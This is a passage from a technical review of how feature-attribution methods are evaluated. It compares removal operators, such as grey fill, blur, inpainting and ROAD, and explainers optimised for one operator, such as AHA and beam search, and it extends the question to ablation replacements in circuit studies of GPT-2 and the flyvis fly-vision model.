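The matched fill was best in three of the four columns and within 0.002 of the best in the fourth. A mismatch reduced SRG by 0.040 on average. When the score used only the order that removes the most influential parts first, the matched fill was again best in three of the four columns, but the average loss fell to 0.008. About four-fifths of the loss in SRG therefore came from removing the least influential parts first.

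Losses were small between the two constant-colour fills, as one would expect of similar operators. Shapley values computed with training-image fill lost almost nothing when tested with mean colour, but those computed with mean colour lost 0.065 when tested with training images. This may be because training-image fill varies from draw to draw, so Shapley values computed with it average over many fills and depend less on any one.

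This result seems to contradict Agarwal and Nguyen's, where the held-out fill did better. The precision of the maps may explain the difference. Agarwal and Nguyen examined 100,000 grey-filled samples from LIME and found that the network assigned about a fifth of them to three classes, jigsaw puzzle, maze and a kind of fungus. For many samples, the network gave the right class a near-zero probability whichever region was hidden, so they gave little information about which region mattered. Blücher and colleagues chose 25 parts so that their Shapley values would converge. A matched fill may help a precise explanation, while a crude fill may make a roughly estimated one too noisy to benefit from matching.

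Under Telea scoring, mismatching the fill lowered the SRG of Shapley values from 0.47 to 0.40 at worst, which was still above LRP's 0.35. PredDiff, which removes one part at a time, scored only 0.33 even with the matched fill. Averaging over many combinations of parts therefore mattered more than matching the fill, probably because pixel flipping also removes many parts together.

Blücher and colleagues conclude that mismatched Shapley values still beat the best alternatives. That holds under Telea scoring, but less clearly under diffusion, which none of the explainers had used. There, with the most influential parts removed first, the improvement over random was 0.22 for Shapley values built with training images, 0.21 for LRP and 0.20 for Shapley values built with mean colour. The diffusion test changed the measure as well as the fill, so we can't tell how much of the smaller gap came from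 the held-out operator.

### Information in the shape of the hole

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the outline of a filled region reveals about an image's class. They trained a network on only the black-and-white masks that attribution methods produced for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

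Remove and Retrain (ROAR) is a benchmark that trains a new classifier on images with the highlighted pixels removed. If the attribution found the right pixels, accuracy should drop. A serious problem for ROAR is that the mask itself can reveal the class. If the mask covers the left side for one class and the right side for another, the new classifier can learn the class from the mask's position. Accuracy then stays high, and a good attribution gets a poor score.

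Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the class C, the mask M and the altered image x′,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how accurate the retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is the quantity of interest. The second is the information in the mask, and the last is what the mask would add once the altered image is known. A constant fill reveals the mask almost exactly, so the last term is nearly zero and barely offsets the second.

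The Remove and Debias (ROAD) benchmark replaces removed pixels with a fill that is hard to spot, and it doesn't retrain the model. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, the method solves for all the missing pixels at once. It then adds a little noise.

The new fill greatly improved agreement between the two removal orders. With retraining, the two orders' rankings of eight attribution methods had a correlation of −0.01 under the constant fill and 0.61 under the new one. Without retraining, the correlations were 0.01 and 0.58. The leak probably isn't the whole explanation, because a classifier that wasn't retrained can't have learned what the holes mean, and the constant fill also made the images less like its training images. The new fill also made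 retraining largely unnecessary, since rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 and 0.94 in the two orders. ROAD took 33 seconds per method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

These correlations compare removal orders under one fill, so they don't measure transfer between operators. ROAD also remains sensitive to the shape of the mask. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) smoothed finished attribution maps, which cannot add information about the model, and found that this usually lowered ROAD accuracy. Lower accuracy counts as a better score when the most important pixels are removed first, so a method can improve its score by producing smoother maps.

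Some recent papers report ROAD alongside deletion and insertion curves. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its new method outperforms the others on the gap between the two removal orders for all three classifiers tested. This is better evidence than the curves alone because it includes a second way of filling in removed features.

### Inpainting towards another class

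Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, replace important regions with realistic evidence for a different class. Their procedure, Stratified Inpainting, masks the 10% to 50% of the image that the attribution ranks highest, in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It then uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to fill the masked area, with the name of the classifier's second most likely class as the prompt. The attribution gets credit only if the classifier now predicts that class, so a crude fill that changes the prediction from a dog to a "jigsaw puzzle" does not count.

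The evaluator then weights each successful change by computing a new attribution map for the second class and measuring what share of the map's top pixels lie in the repainted region or were already important for that class. Because the method under test produces this map, it influences its own score. The procedure also excludes images whose second class Stable Diffusion cannot draw recognisably, which left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for two of the networks.

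Cohen and colleagues compared how far each test separates real attributions from random maps. They rescaled each test's scores to run from 0 to 1 and took the distance between the random map's score and the real methods' average score.

| Test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Stratified Inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

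The standard tests separated real maps from random ones poorly in several cases, especially with mean colour. On a vision transformer, Stratified Inpainting scored 0.57, about the same as blur and mean colour, while deletion scored 0.19. The score doesn't depend on which maps are rated higher, so a test that rated random maps far above real ones would also score well.

On the convolutional networks, the standard tests ranked SmoothGrad first, while Stratified Inpainting favoured Grad-CAM or a related method. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered pixels produce strange images under the standard fills. But they acknowledge that Stable Diffusion also has trouble painting an object into scattered holes. A compact Grad-CAM region leaves room for a whole animal, so the new ranking could partly reflect what Stable Diffusion can draw.

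In their user study, 22 people gave 656 answers about which of two maps better fitted an image and its predicted class. Every pair came from a case where Stratified Inpainting and a standard test ranked the two maps differently. Participants strongly favoured the map that Stratified Inpainting ranked higher, and they agreed well with one another (mean Fleiss' kappa 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is evidence that the maps look sensible to people, but only weak evidence that they describe the network, because people may prefer a neat blob on the animal even when the classifier relied on the surrounding water.

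### Would a realistic operator solve the problem?

The argument for realistic removal operators is that a network's behaviour on strange images is weak evidence of its behaviour on ordinary ones. Agarwal and Nguyen moved a large square across 1,000 photographs and looked only at positions outside the object's bounding box. Grey squares changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, while inpainted squares changed it by 0.04. The network may use some of the background, but much of the extra change probably came from the grey itself.

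These three methods all aim for realistic images but guide what fills the hole differently. Blücher and colleagues use a diffusion model that is not given the class. Cohen and colleagues steer theirs towards the second class. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, steer theirs away from the predicted class, arguing that an ordinary inpainter may add new evidence for it. The methods could therefore fill the same hole with a similar bird, a different species or an empty branch, and the beak's measured effect would differ each time.

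Zhu and colleagues' correction could itself cause some of the measured drop. During generation, they repeatedly change the image to lower the tested classifier's probability for the image's original class. Researchers use a similar process to create adversarial examples, which fool a classifier with changes that people barely notice. The correction also pulls the image towards the distribution of real photographs, which should limit this effect but may not eliminate it.

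Even with a perfect generator, researchers must choose whether to replace the missing part of an image with content that fits the rest of the image or with content drawn from the whole dataset regardless of context. If the replacement has to fit, a part that the rest of the image fully determines has no effect, because the generator always restores it. Drawing from the whole dataset can give the same part a large effect, but it may also produce unrealistic images, such as a sparrow with a duck's bill. The first method measures what the part adds to its context, while the second measures how the network responds when the part changes independently.

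The alternative is to train the network on inputs with crude fills, as IDSDS does, but this too covers only those fills.

Evaluators also have to choose a removal operator for text and time series. They can drop a word, mask it or replace it with one suggested by a language model, and they can set a stretch of a sensor recording to zero or interpolate across it. Blücher and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on language models by Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, which also found that the same replacement can affect different models very differently, so a replacement that is harmless for one language model needs to be checked again on another.

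### Agreement about methods and transfer of one explanation

As with the different fills in IDSDS, two benchmarks can agree about methods even if their operators rank the parts of an image differently. Suppose that on every image, method X's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with both the effects of grey fill and those of inpainting, while method Y's have a correlation of 0.2 with both. Both benchmarks rank X above Y, but by the bound given earlier, the correlation between the two sets of effects could be anywhere from 0.16 − 0.84 = −0.68 to 0.16 + 0.84 = 1.

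Conversely, if two operators rank the parts almost identically, an explanation that fits one will fit the other, but two methods with nearly equal scores may still swap places. Counting distinct rankings, as in the drop from 17 or 23 to 7, treats such a swap as a disagreement.

SRG and ROAD therefore help with choosing an attribution method for general use. Checking whether a classifier used the beak in a particular bird photograph requires a transfer test on that photograph, which would be easy to run with the five fills from Blücher and colleagues.

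## Explainers optimised for one operator

Some explainers search for the attribution that scores best on a removal test. The search can run separately on each input, or a neural network can learn to produce high-scoring attributions for any input. In both cases the removal operator is part of the objective, so the explainer may favour patterns that lower the model's score only because of the values that replace the removed features.

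### Masks that exploit their fill

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, learn a mask with a value m between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it completely. With a constant fill μ, a pixel x becomes mx + (1 − m)μ. Gradient descent then minimises

q(altered image) + λ Σ(1 − m),

which favours the smallest removal that destroys the class score.

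This objective doesn't require the mask to cover an object. Intermediate mask values can shift each pixel anywhere between its own colour and the fill. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 pixels, which is enough freedom to create a faint pattern that fools the classifier, as an adversarial example does. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows a mask that meets the objective very well but is useless as an attribution. It barely changes a photograph of a tabby cat, yet the classifier no longer recognises the cat.

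Fong and Vedaldi had the same problem. One of their masks, learned with a constant fill, added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting a pole. Another, learned to lower the score under constant, noise and blur fills together, produced swirls along the rim of a cup, so using several fills didn't prevent artefacts by itself. Both masks were already penalised for roughness, at the usual weight for the pole and a tenth of that for the cup.

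Their solution is to restrict the mask further. They learn it at 28 by 28 values and enlarge it eightfold, and they randomly shift the image by up to three pixels during the search so that the mask doesn't depend on exact alignment. They also use blur as the standard fill, because it makes sharp colour contrasts harder to create. Covert and colleagues consider these tricks key to the visual appeal of the results. But *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a blur strong enough to remove much information is also more likely to add artefacts.

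Fong and Vedaldi also ran an early test with held-out operators. They simplified their blur-based masks into plain regions and used them to edit 5,000 photographs with blur, constant colour and noise. The class score fell quickly under all three fills as the regions grew, so the masks also worked with fills other than blur. But the test didn't include random regions of the same size for comparison, and a large grey or noisy area can lower the score even when it misses the object, as the earlier freight-car photograph showed.

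Dabkowski and Gal replaced the search on each image with a trained network that produces a mask in a single pass. They trained one network per classifier on 250,000 ImageNet photographs. The objective favours small, smooth masks that preserve the class score when only the highlighted region is visible and sharply lower it when that region is removed. They expected fewer artefacts from using one network for all images, because it can't easily learn a separate adversarial pattern for each one.

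They also changed the fill at random during training. Half the time it was a blurred copy of the photograph, and otherwise it was a random colour with added noise. They report that this greatly improved the masks but give no scores for a network trained with a single fill.

Their evaluation used the cropping test that Chang and colleagues later adopted. Cropping is a held-out operator here because it removes the surroundings without filling them. Lower scores are better on this test, and on the classifier GoogLeNet the trained masks scored 0.318, gradient maps 0.451 and a box in the centre of the image 0.645. However, the dataset's own object boxes scored 0.284 without using the classifier. A good score can therefore come from locating the object, whether or not the classifier relied on all of it.

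### How Learn to Rank optimises deletion and insertion

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a network called AHA to do well on the deletion and insertion metrics. The training loss is the average class probability during deletion minus the average during insertion. If deletion and insertion use the same fill, the loss is the symmetric relevance gain (SRG) with its sign reversed, so training AHA directly maximises the measure that Blücher and colleagues proposed for comparing explainers.

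The difficulty is that both metrics depend only on the order of the scores. A tiny change in one score usually leaves the order alone, so the metric doesn't move and gradient descent has nothing to follow. AHA therefore replaces sorting with a gradual version:

1. Divide the attribution map into N squares and average the scores in each, which gives a score aᵢ for every region.
2. Give the N ranks evenly spaced target values, from p₁ = 1 down to pₙ = 1/N. For each region and rank, compute −(aᵢ − pⱼ)², add random noise and divide by a temperature τ.
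3. Exponentiate these values and rescale the rows and columns in turn, 30 times, until each sums to about 1. Each entry is now the share of a rank that a region holds.
4. For the image with k regions removed, add up each region's shares of the first k ranks and fade the region towards the fill by that amount.

With no noise and τ = 1, two regions with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 get 54% and 46% of the top rank, so both are about half faded in the first deletion image. With scores of 3 and −1, the shares are 88% and 12%. Any small change in a score now changes the image slightly, and the classifier's response shows which score to raise. Training also tends to push the scores apart, because fully removing the important region makes the probability fall sooner.

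Training updates only the final layers of AHA, while the classifier and a large pretrained image encoder stay fixed. It takes about 4.5 hours on four GPUs. To stop AHA from exploiting individual pixels, Schinagl and colleagues vary the grid from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28, shift it at random and penalise isolated peaks. Like the coarse masks of 2017, these measures limit the patterns that the explainer can produce, but it can still learn where the classifier reacts most strongly to the fill.

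At test time, AHA can refine its map with a few more gradient steps on the image being explained, using the same loss without the random noise. Three steps increase the runtime from 0.016 to 0.547 seconds on the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

On that network, AHA's insertion-minus-deletion score was 0.473 without refinement and 0.527 with three refinement steps, averaged over black, mean-colour and blurred fills on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The strongest rival, TIS, scored 0.496, and integrated gradients scored 0.369. Schinagl and colleagues name the same three fills when they define the metrics AHA is trained on, so these scores don't test AHA on held-out fills. All three fills are held out for TIS, because it drops patches from the transformer's input without replacing them.

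### Which of the other metrics change the operator

Schinagl and colleagues report several further metrics, but most are different summaries of the same kinds of removal. One pair tracks the classifier's accuracy instead of its probability as the same pixels are removed. Another test fades each pixel according to its score and measures the average loss of confidence. TIS did best on this test, with a loss of 11.2%, compared with 12.5% for refined AHA and 15.9% for unrefined AHA. Another metric, MAS, also takes the size of the scores into account.

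ROAD is the exception because it uses its own neighbour-averaging fill. The table shows results on 5,000 images that ViT-B/16 classified with high confidence. Each column gives the difference between the two removal orders, and higher is better. The explainer MDA optimises deletion and insertion separately on every image, and ViT-CX scores patches by their effect on the output.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | MAS | ROAD |
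|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, unrefined | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.555 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.230 | 0.543 |
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.174 | 0.463 |

AHA stays first under ROAD, but its lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012, and MDA drops from 0.059 above TIS to 0.045 below it. Explainers that had overfitted to their operator would produce this pattern. The gap sizes aren't strictly comparable because the columns use different scales, but MDA's drop below TIS doesn't depend on the scale.

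Even with ordinary fills, MDA's lead over TIS depended on the evaluation protocol. The first column follows MDA's own protocol, which replaces deleted pixels with black and inserts pixels into a blurred image, with the amount of blur chosen for each photograph. On the full validation set, when deletion and insertion used the same fill, MDA trailed TIS with black, mean colour and blur.

ROAD is only a mild change of operator for an explainer tested on blur, because ROAD averages neighbours, which also produces a smooth fill. The ROAD comparison leaves out refined AHA, the version most likely to overfit because it optimises the loss again on each test image.

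High scores don't require much knowledge of the network being explained. Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA on a related transformer, ViT-B/32, and applied it to ViT-B/16 without retraining. It scored 0.650 on insertion minus deletion, 9% below the version trained for ViT-B/16 but above MDA, which had optimised its maps on ViT-B/16. They suggest that accurate classifiers rely on similar evidence from the object. If so, a good outline of the object may be enough for a high score.

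That becomes a problem when a classifier relies on something else. In another experiment, they added a white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and fine-tuned the classifier until it used the circle as a shortcut. An AHA network trained on the original classifier highlighted the usual features of the class and missed the circle. Refining the map on the new classifier, by optimising it for the individual image, gradually moved it towards the circle.

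### Searching for the best ranking of words

If a metric really measures the quality of an explanation, there seems to be no reason to use an explainer that doesn't maximise it. Zhou and Shah (2022) raise this point in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* and test it on a language model that classifies the sentiment of film-review sentences.

The first metric, comprehensiveness, is the average drop in the model's score as words are removed, most important first. The second, sufficiency, is the average remaining shortfall as words are added back to an empty sentence in the same order, so lower is better. SRG is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

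An average sentence has 19 words and about 10¹⁷ possible rankings, too many to check. But the metric is a sum with one term for each number of words removed, so a partial ranking already has a partial score. Zhou and Shah's beam search tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, extends each with every remaining word, and repeats until the rankings are complete. Finally, it shifts the words' attribution scores so that their signs match the effects of deleting each word alone as closely as possible.

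| Explainer | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Agreement with single-word deletions | Words removed before the prediction changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 0.438 | 25.2% |
| LIME | 0.649 | 0.527 | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.369 | 36.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 0.369 | 39.6% |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 1.000 | 40.6% |
| Gradient | 0.218 | 0.162 | 54.5% |
| Random | 0.006 | 0.004 | 72.3% |

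Beam search clearly scores best on the objective it optimises and took slightly less time than LIME (4.37 against 4.75 seconds). With a beam width of one, it still scored 0.697 in 0.38 seconds. But it scores lower than LIME on agreement with single-word deletions, where occlusion scores 1 by construction. All three columns measure the effects of deleting words in the same way, so an optimised explanation can do worse on another measure of these deletions even when the operator stays the same.

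Zhou and Shah checked for overfitting in two other ways. They added noise to the rankings, reasoning that scores based on a few fragile word combinations would collapse. Beam search's scores fell slightly faster than the others on some metrics, but it kept its lead on the metrics where it had one. They also retrained the model on sentences with random labels and planted text that revealed the label. Beam search, LIME and occlusion all found single planted words perfectly. When whole sentences were planted in only one class, 92% of beam search's top-ranked words were planted, compared with 84% for LIME. When both classes had planted sentences, beam search did worse than LIME (67% against 72%).

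The planted text is the stronger evidence, because its correct answer doesn't come from a removal test. But neither check measures overfitting to the operator. All the removal metrics delete words without replacing them, which can leave ungrammatical sentences, and Zhou and Shah explicitly set aside the choice of replacement. Repeating the comparison with another way of removing words would test for this overfitting.

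They argue more broadly that one can derive an explainer from any metric by maximising it, and a metric from any explainer by measuring closeness to its output. Scoring best on one metric is therefore weak evidence that an explainer is better in general. They recommend testing whether explanations help people with practical tasks, such as finding spurious correlations or auditing a model for fairness.

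### When optimising the metric is legitimate

If the metric defines what the user wants, the explanation that maximises it is the right one. For example, a user may want to know which few words to delete to reverse a prediction, and a search over deletions finds those words.

TRACE, the method in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), samples sets of a fixed number of image regions and scores each set by the model's output when only those regions are visible. It then makes the regions in the best sets more likely to be sampled in the next round. When the resulting masks were used to edit images, a single edit corrected 94.4% of the cases in a test of hallucinated objects for one visual question-answering model and 96.0% for another. If the goal is to correct the answer with this edit, the success rate is the relevant result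 and no second operator is needed. The broader claim that the model relied on those regions when it made the mistake should also hold with another fill.

For claims of that kind, the metric is only a proxy for the model's reliance on a feature. Optimising a proxy can still help for a while, and AHA's first place under ROAD suggests that it did. Fong and Vedaldi's unrestricted masks show how it fails once the search has too much freedom. The objective keeps improving even then, so it can't be used to detect the failure. AHA's insertion score, for example, rises with every refinement step. Scoring the attributions under a held-out operator after each step would show whether the gain carries over, and a fall in that score would be a reason to stop refining.

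### Separate operators for fitting, selection and testing

A sound protocol splits operators into training, validation and test sets, as is standard for data in machine learning. A researcher might fit the explainer with mean colour and blur, then use pixels from other photographs to choose the grid size, the penalties and the number of refinement steps. The final test would use an operator not used in either stage, such as dropping patches from a vision transformer. Any refinement at test time should use only the fitting operators. The test operator should also differ in kind from the others, since a switch from grey to black would reveal little.

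Two baselines would make the result easier to interpret. One is a set of random maps as smooth as the real ones, because smoothing alone can improve a ROAD score. The other is an outline of the object made without the classifier, which would show how much of the score comes from locating the object.

The researcher should also measure how well the fitting and test operators agree on the effects of individual parts. An explainer that captured the fitting effects perfectly would get a final test score equal to this agreement, so only a lower score suggests overfitting. For deletion and insertion curves, the researcher can instead optimise a second explainer directly for the test operator to see how high a score is achievable.

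Fitting an explainer to several operators should help if the operators' specific effects partly cancel, as in the earlier model of shared and operator-specific effects. Of the work described here, Dabkowski and Gal come closest to testing this. They train with random fills and evaluate with crops, but they don't compare against training with a single fill, so they can't show that the variety caused the good result. "Attribution transfer" sounds similar, but Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) use the term in *TVE* for applying one explainer to new classification tasks, and they define removal as setting patches to zero.

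Researchers could test AHA directly by training it once with grey fill and once with a random choice of grey, blur, noise or pixels from other photographs, then comparing the two versions under an operator that neither had used. At the reported training time, both runs together would take about nine hours on four GPUs.

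## The same test on components inside networks

Attributions can also score a network's internal components, including units (single neurons or larger blocks), the connections between them, and learned features, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons. The matching intervention is ablation, in which researchers overwrite a component's activity while the network runs and record how the output changes. As with pixels, they have to choose what to replace it with.

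Zero is the simplest replacement, but it is as arbitrary as grey paint, because many components are never close to zero in normal use. Other options are the component's mean activity over a set of inputs and its activity on one other input, which researchers call activation patching or resampling. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that zeros and random noise can push a model far from its usual states, while the mean and another input's activity keep it closer. These last two also preserve whatever is the same for all the inputs. If a component always helps with grammar and also tracks a name, replacing its activity with the mean over similar sentences removes the name but keeps the grammar.

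### Circuits in language models

Much of this work looks for circuits, small sets of components that supposedly account for most of a model's performance on one task. The best-studied example is a circuit in the language model GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "After Ana and Tom met, Tom handed the book to". To test it, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's preference for "Ana" over "Tom" remains. The score is the difference between the two names' logits after ablation, as a percentage of the difference in the full model.

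Miller and colleagues list six choices in designing such a test and show that seven earlier studies all made them differently. The choices include the replacement value and whether to overwrite a component's output for every later component or only along a single connection. The researchers who found the GPT-2 circuit defined it by its connections but tested it by overwriting whole components, which disturbs many more pathways.

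A third choice is the direction of the test. An evaluator can run the original sentence and overwrite everything outside the circuit, so that information about the names can flow only through the circuit. Or the evaluator can run a sentence with other names and copy the activity from the original sentence into the circuit's components. The second test is easier to pass because information can leave the circuit through connections that don't belong to it. Both tests compare the result with the full model's output, and researchers call both scores faithfulness.

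Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores for known circuits are very sensitive to such choices, and concluded that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. *FlyHack* cites Li and Janson's *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (2024) for the similar point that a single component's measured importance depends on what replaces it.

### Measuring every connection in a fly-vision model

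*FlyHack*, from October 2026, is the most complete test of this kind because its network is small enough to measure every connection's effect. The network, flyvis, models the fruit fly's visual system using the fly's known wiring. It has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types and 1.5 million connections. All connections from one neuron type to another share one adjustable strength and form one class, giving 604 connection classes. The network learned to estimate motion from film clips.

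The experiment uses ten trained copies of the network and two behaviours. In the first, the network sees drifting stripes and reports motion in the correct direction. In the second, the stripes swap black and white at every step, and the network reports motion in the reverse direction. If M is the strength of the response in the intact network and Mⱼ its strength after an intervention on connection class j, the effect of j is

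eⱼ = (M − Mⱼ) / M.

The test swaps the current that a connection delivers for one of four replacements. The first is zero, and the second is the connection's average current during the same movie. The third is its average over six other movies, with stripes moving in other directions. The fourth is its frame-by-frame current from the movie for the other behaviour. The 604 connection classes, ten networks, two behaviours and four replacements give 48,320 effects, and the author measured each one three times.

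*FlyHack* calls the third replacement the "held-out mean" because the average comes from movies that the test doesn't use. That name refers to the data and doesn't make the replacement a held-out operator in the sense used here, since an attribution built for this replacement and tested on it is a matched evaluation. To avoid confusion, the text below calls it the other-movie mean.

Inserting a connection's average over the same movie leaks information about what is on the screen, because that average differs from movie to movie. The author searched for small sets of connections that could reproduce the network's responses to at least six of eight clips while all the other connections carried their same-movie averages. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But in 13 of those 16, the set contained no path from the light-sensitive cells to the output, so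 it could not have been processing the image. With zeros instead of averages, the search found no successful set of up to 60 connections in any of the ten networks.

The replacement restored part of what it was meant to remove, as an inpainter does when it paints a beak back in. This made circuits that could not work look sufficient.

Even the choice between the two kinds of mean changed the ranking of the connections. The rank correlation between the effects measured with each mean was 0.79 for the first behaviour and 0.70 for the second, although on average about 16 of the 20 strongest connections were the same.

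### Building a gradient score for a given replacement

Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of removing each connection without removing any. It computes the gradient of the output once, in the intact network, and assumes that the output changes in a straight line. Zeroing connection j lowers its strength from wⱼ to 0, so the predicted drop in the response is

wⱼ × ∂M/∂wⱼ.

If a replacement current rⱼ flows in when the connection is cut, the prediction has to take that current into account:

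wⱼ × ∂M/∂wⱼ − ⟨∇ₓM, rⱼ⟩.

Here ∇ₓM is the output's sensitivity to extra current arriving at each neuron, and the angle brackets denote the sum over neurons of this sensitivity times the replacement current. The correction credits the replacement with the part of the response that it sustains.

In an invented example, one connection delivers a current of 10 during the test movie and 9.5 on average in other movies, while a second delivers 3 during the test movie and 0 on average in others. Each unit of current adds 1 to the output. Zeroing the connections lowers the output by 10 and 3, so the first matters more. Replacing them with their other-movie means lowers it by 0.5 and 3, which reverses the ranking because almost none of the first connection's current is specific to the test movie.

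Integrated gradients needs a different change. For zeroing, it raises all 604 connection strengths together from zero to their trained values and averages the gradients along the way. For another replacement, it starts with all the replacement currents on and fades them out as the strengths rise. This still doesn't fully match the test, which replaces one connection while the other 603 stay intact. KernelSHAP has a similar mismatch when the target removes one part at a time.

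The table shows how well each version predicted the measured effects. The two Spearman columns cover all 604 connection classes and are averaged over the ten networks. AUROC shows how well a score separates the true top 20 from the other connections. The last column gives the share of the attribution's top 20 that is also in the true top 20.

| Method | Built for | Tested on | Spearman, first behaviour | Spearman, second behaviour | AUROC | Correct in top 20 |
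|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge patching | Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 50% |
| Edge patching | Zero | Other-movie mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 | 49% |
| Edge patching | Other-movie mean | Other-movie mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 66% |
| Edge patching | Zero | Other behaviour | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.943 | 48% |
| Edge patching | Other behaviour | Other behaviour | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 | 57% |
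| Integrated gradients | Zero | Zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 0.936 | 47% |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Other-movie mean | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.918 | 44% |
| Integrated gradients | Other-movie mean | Other-movie mean | 0.565 | 0.385 | 0.947 | 51% |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Other behaviour | 0.218 | −0.061 | 0.927 | 45% |
| Integrated gradients | Other behaviour | Other behaviour | 0.638 | 0.118 | 0.948 | 49% |

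Averaged over both behaviours, edge patching built for zeroing has a correlation of 0.893 with the effects of zeroing but only 0.126 with the effects of using the other-movie mean. The correlation falls more steeply than endpoint M's does on the synthetic birds. Building the score for the other-movie mean instead raises the correlation with that mean's effects to 0.872. AUROC changes much less, from 0.933 to 0.970.

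### Finding the top components without ordering the rest

A score can rank the strongest connections near the top and still have a very low rank correlation, because the top 20 make up only 3% of the 604. A score that ranked exactly the right 20 first and the other 584 in random order would have an AUROC of 1 but an expected Spearman correlation of only about 0.10. The AUROC of 0.933 and the rank correlation of 0.126 are therefore compatible.

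The zero-built score also gets much of the order wrong among the connections that a researcher would want to study. Among the connections with the 100 largest measured effects, it had a correlation of 0.132, compared with 0.783 for the score built for the other-movie mean. A score that perfectly separated the top 20 of these 100 from the other 80, but ordered each group at random, would still reach about 0.48.

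An AUROC of 0.933 is also less impressive than it sounds, because with 584 connections outside the true top 20, an average member of the top 20 has about 39 weaker connections ranked above it. With the matched score, it has about 18. As the last column of the table shows, a researcher who studied the 20 highest-scoring connections would find about 10 of the true top 20 with the mismatched score and 13 with the matched one.

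The sign of the effects could widen the gap between the two measures. If the true top 20 includes strong effects in both directions, a score with the right sizes and the wrong signs would still recover it but have a low signed rank correlation.

Which connections make the top 20 also depends on the replacement. For the first behaviour, an average of 6.6 connections were in the top 20 under all three replacements (zero, the other-movie mean and the other behaviour's current). For the second, the average was 5.3. Both overlaps are far larger than chance would produce, but about 14 of the top 20 under any one replacement drop out under at least one of the others. A researcher looking for connections that matter however they are removed could start with the shared ones.

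The author predicted in the scripts, before the runs, that AUROC would be at most 0.75 for the second behaviour in at least six of the ten networks, but the average was about 0.94.

A correct ranking of single connections still doesn't identify a working circuit, because many connections with small individual effects are needed together. When the author kept only the connections with the largest true effects and set the rest to zero, the network needed a median of 320 of the 604 connections to reproduce at least six of the eight clips.

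### Is the method at fault?

The author thinks the mismatch is mostly between the causal question and how the attribution was constructed, and that the methods themselves did not fail. Edge patching supports this view well, because the same method, with the same kind of gradient, predicts either set of effects once it accounts for the replacement.

The network itself also responds differently to the two replacements. The bound from the theory section applies to these averages too. A score can correlate at 0.900 with one set of effects and 0.190 with the other only if the two sets correlate with each other at no more than 0.60. For the second behaviour, the limit is 0.52. With limits this low, no single ranking could have matched both sets closely for either behaviour.

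Integrated gradients fits the author's view less well. Its correlation for the second behaviour was only 0.118, even when it was built for the other behaviour's current and tested on it. Part of the error probably arises because its path changes all the connections together, but that path is part of the method.

Rebuilding a score also requires knowing the test in advance. The 0.872 comes from a score built for the same replacement used in the test, so it shows that a linear approximation works in this network, not that any one score transfers. Failed transfer has two readings, and the author adopts the one in which the operators measure different things. That reading supports only claims that specify the replacement.

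A useful further test would compare the score built for the other-movie mean with the effects of substituting the other behaviour's current. *FlyHack* tests scores built for replacement with zero on other replacements, but it doesn't test this pair. Both replacements in the pair keep some of a connection's usual activity, so scores might transfer much better between them than from zero.

The results come from one architecture and two measured responses. The second response is weak, at most about 2% of the first in six of the ten networks. Dividing by a small M doesn't change the order of the effects within a network, but a weak response is easier to disturb. The other-movie means come from the same kinds of striped pattern as the test movies, so they may be unusually suitable replacements. The ten networks are the ones the released package ranks best, by an error score whose exact origin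 is undocumented.

### Learned features and the size of the step

Single neurons in a language model often respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activity at one layer as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Each feature has a direction in the model's activity. Ablation usually sets a feature to zero, while steering adds a multiple of its direction to make it stronger or weaker.

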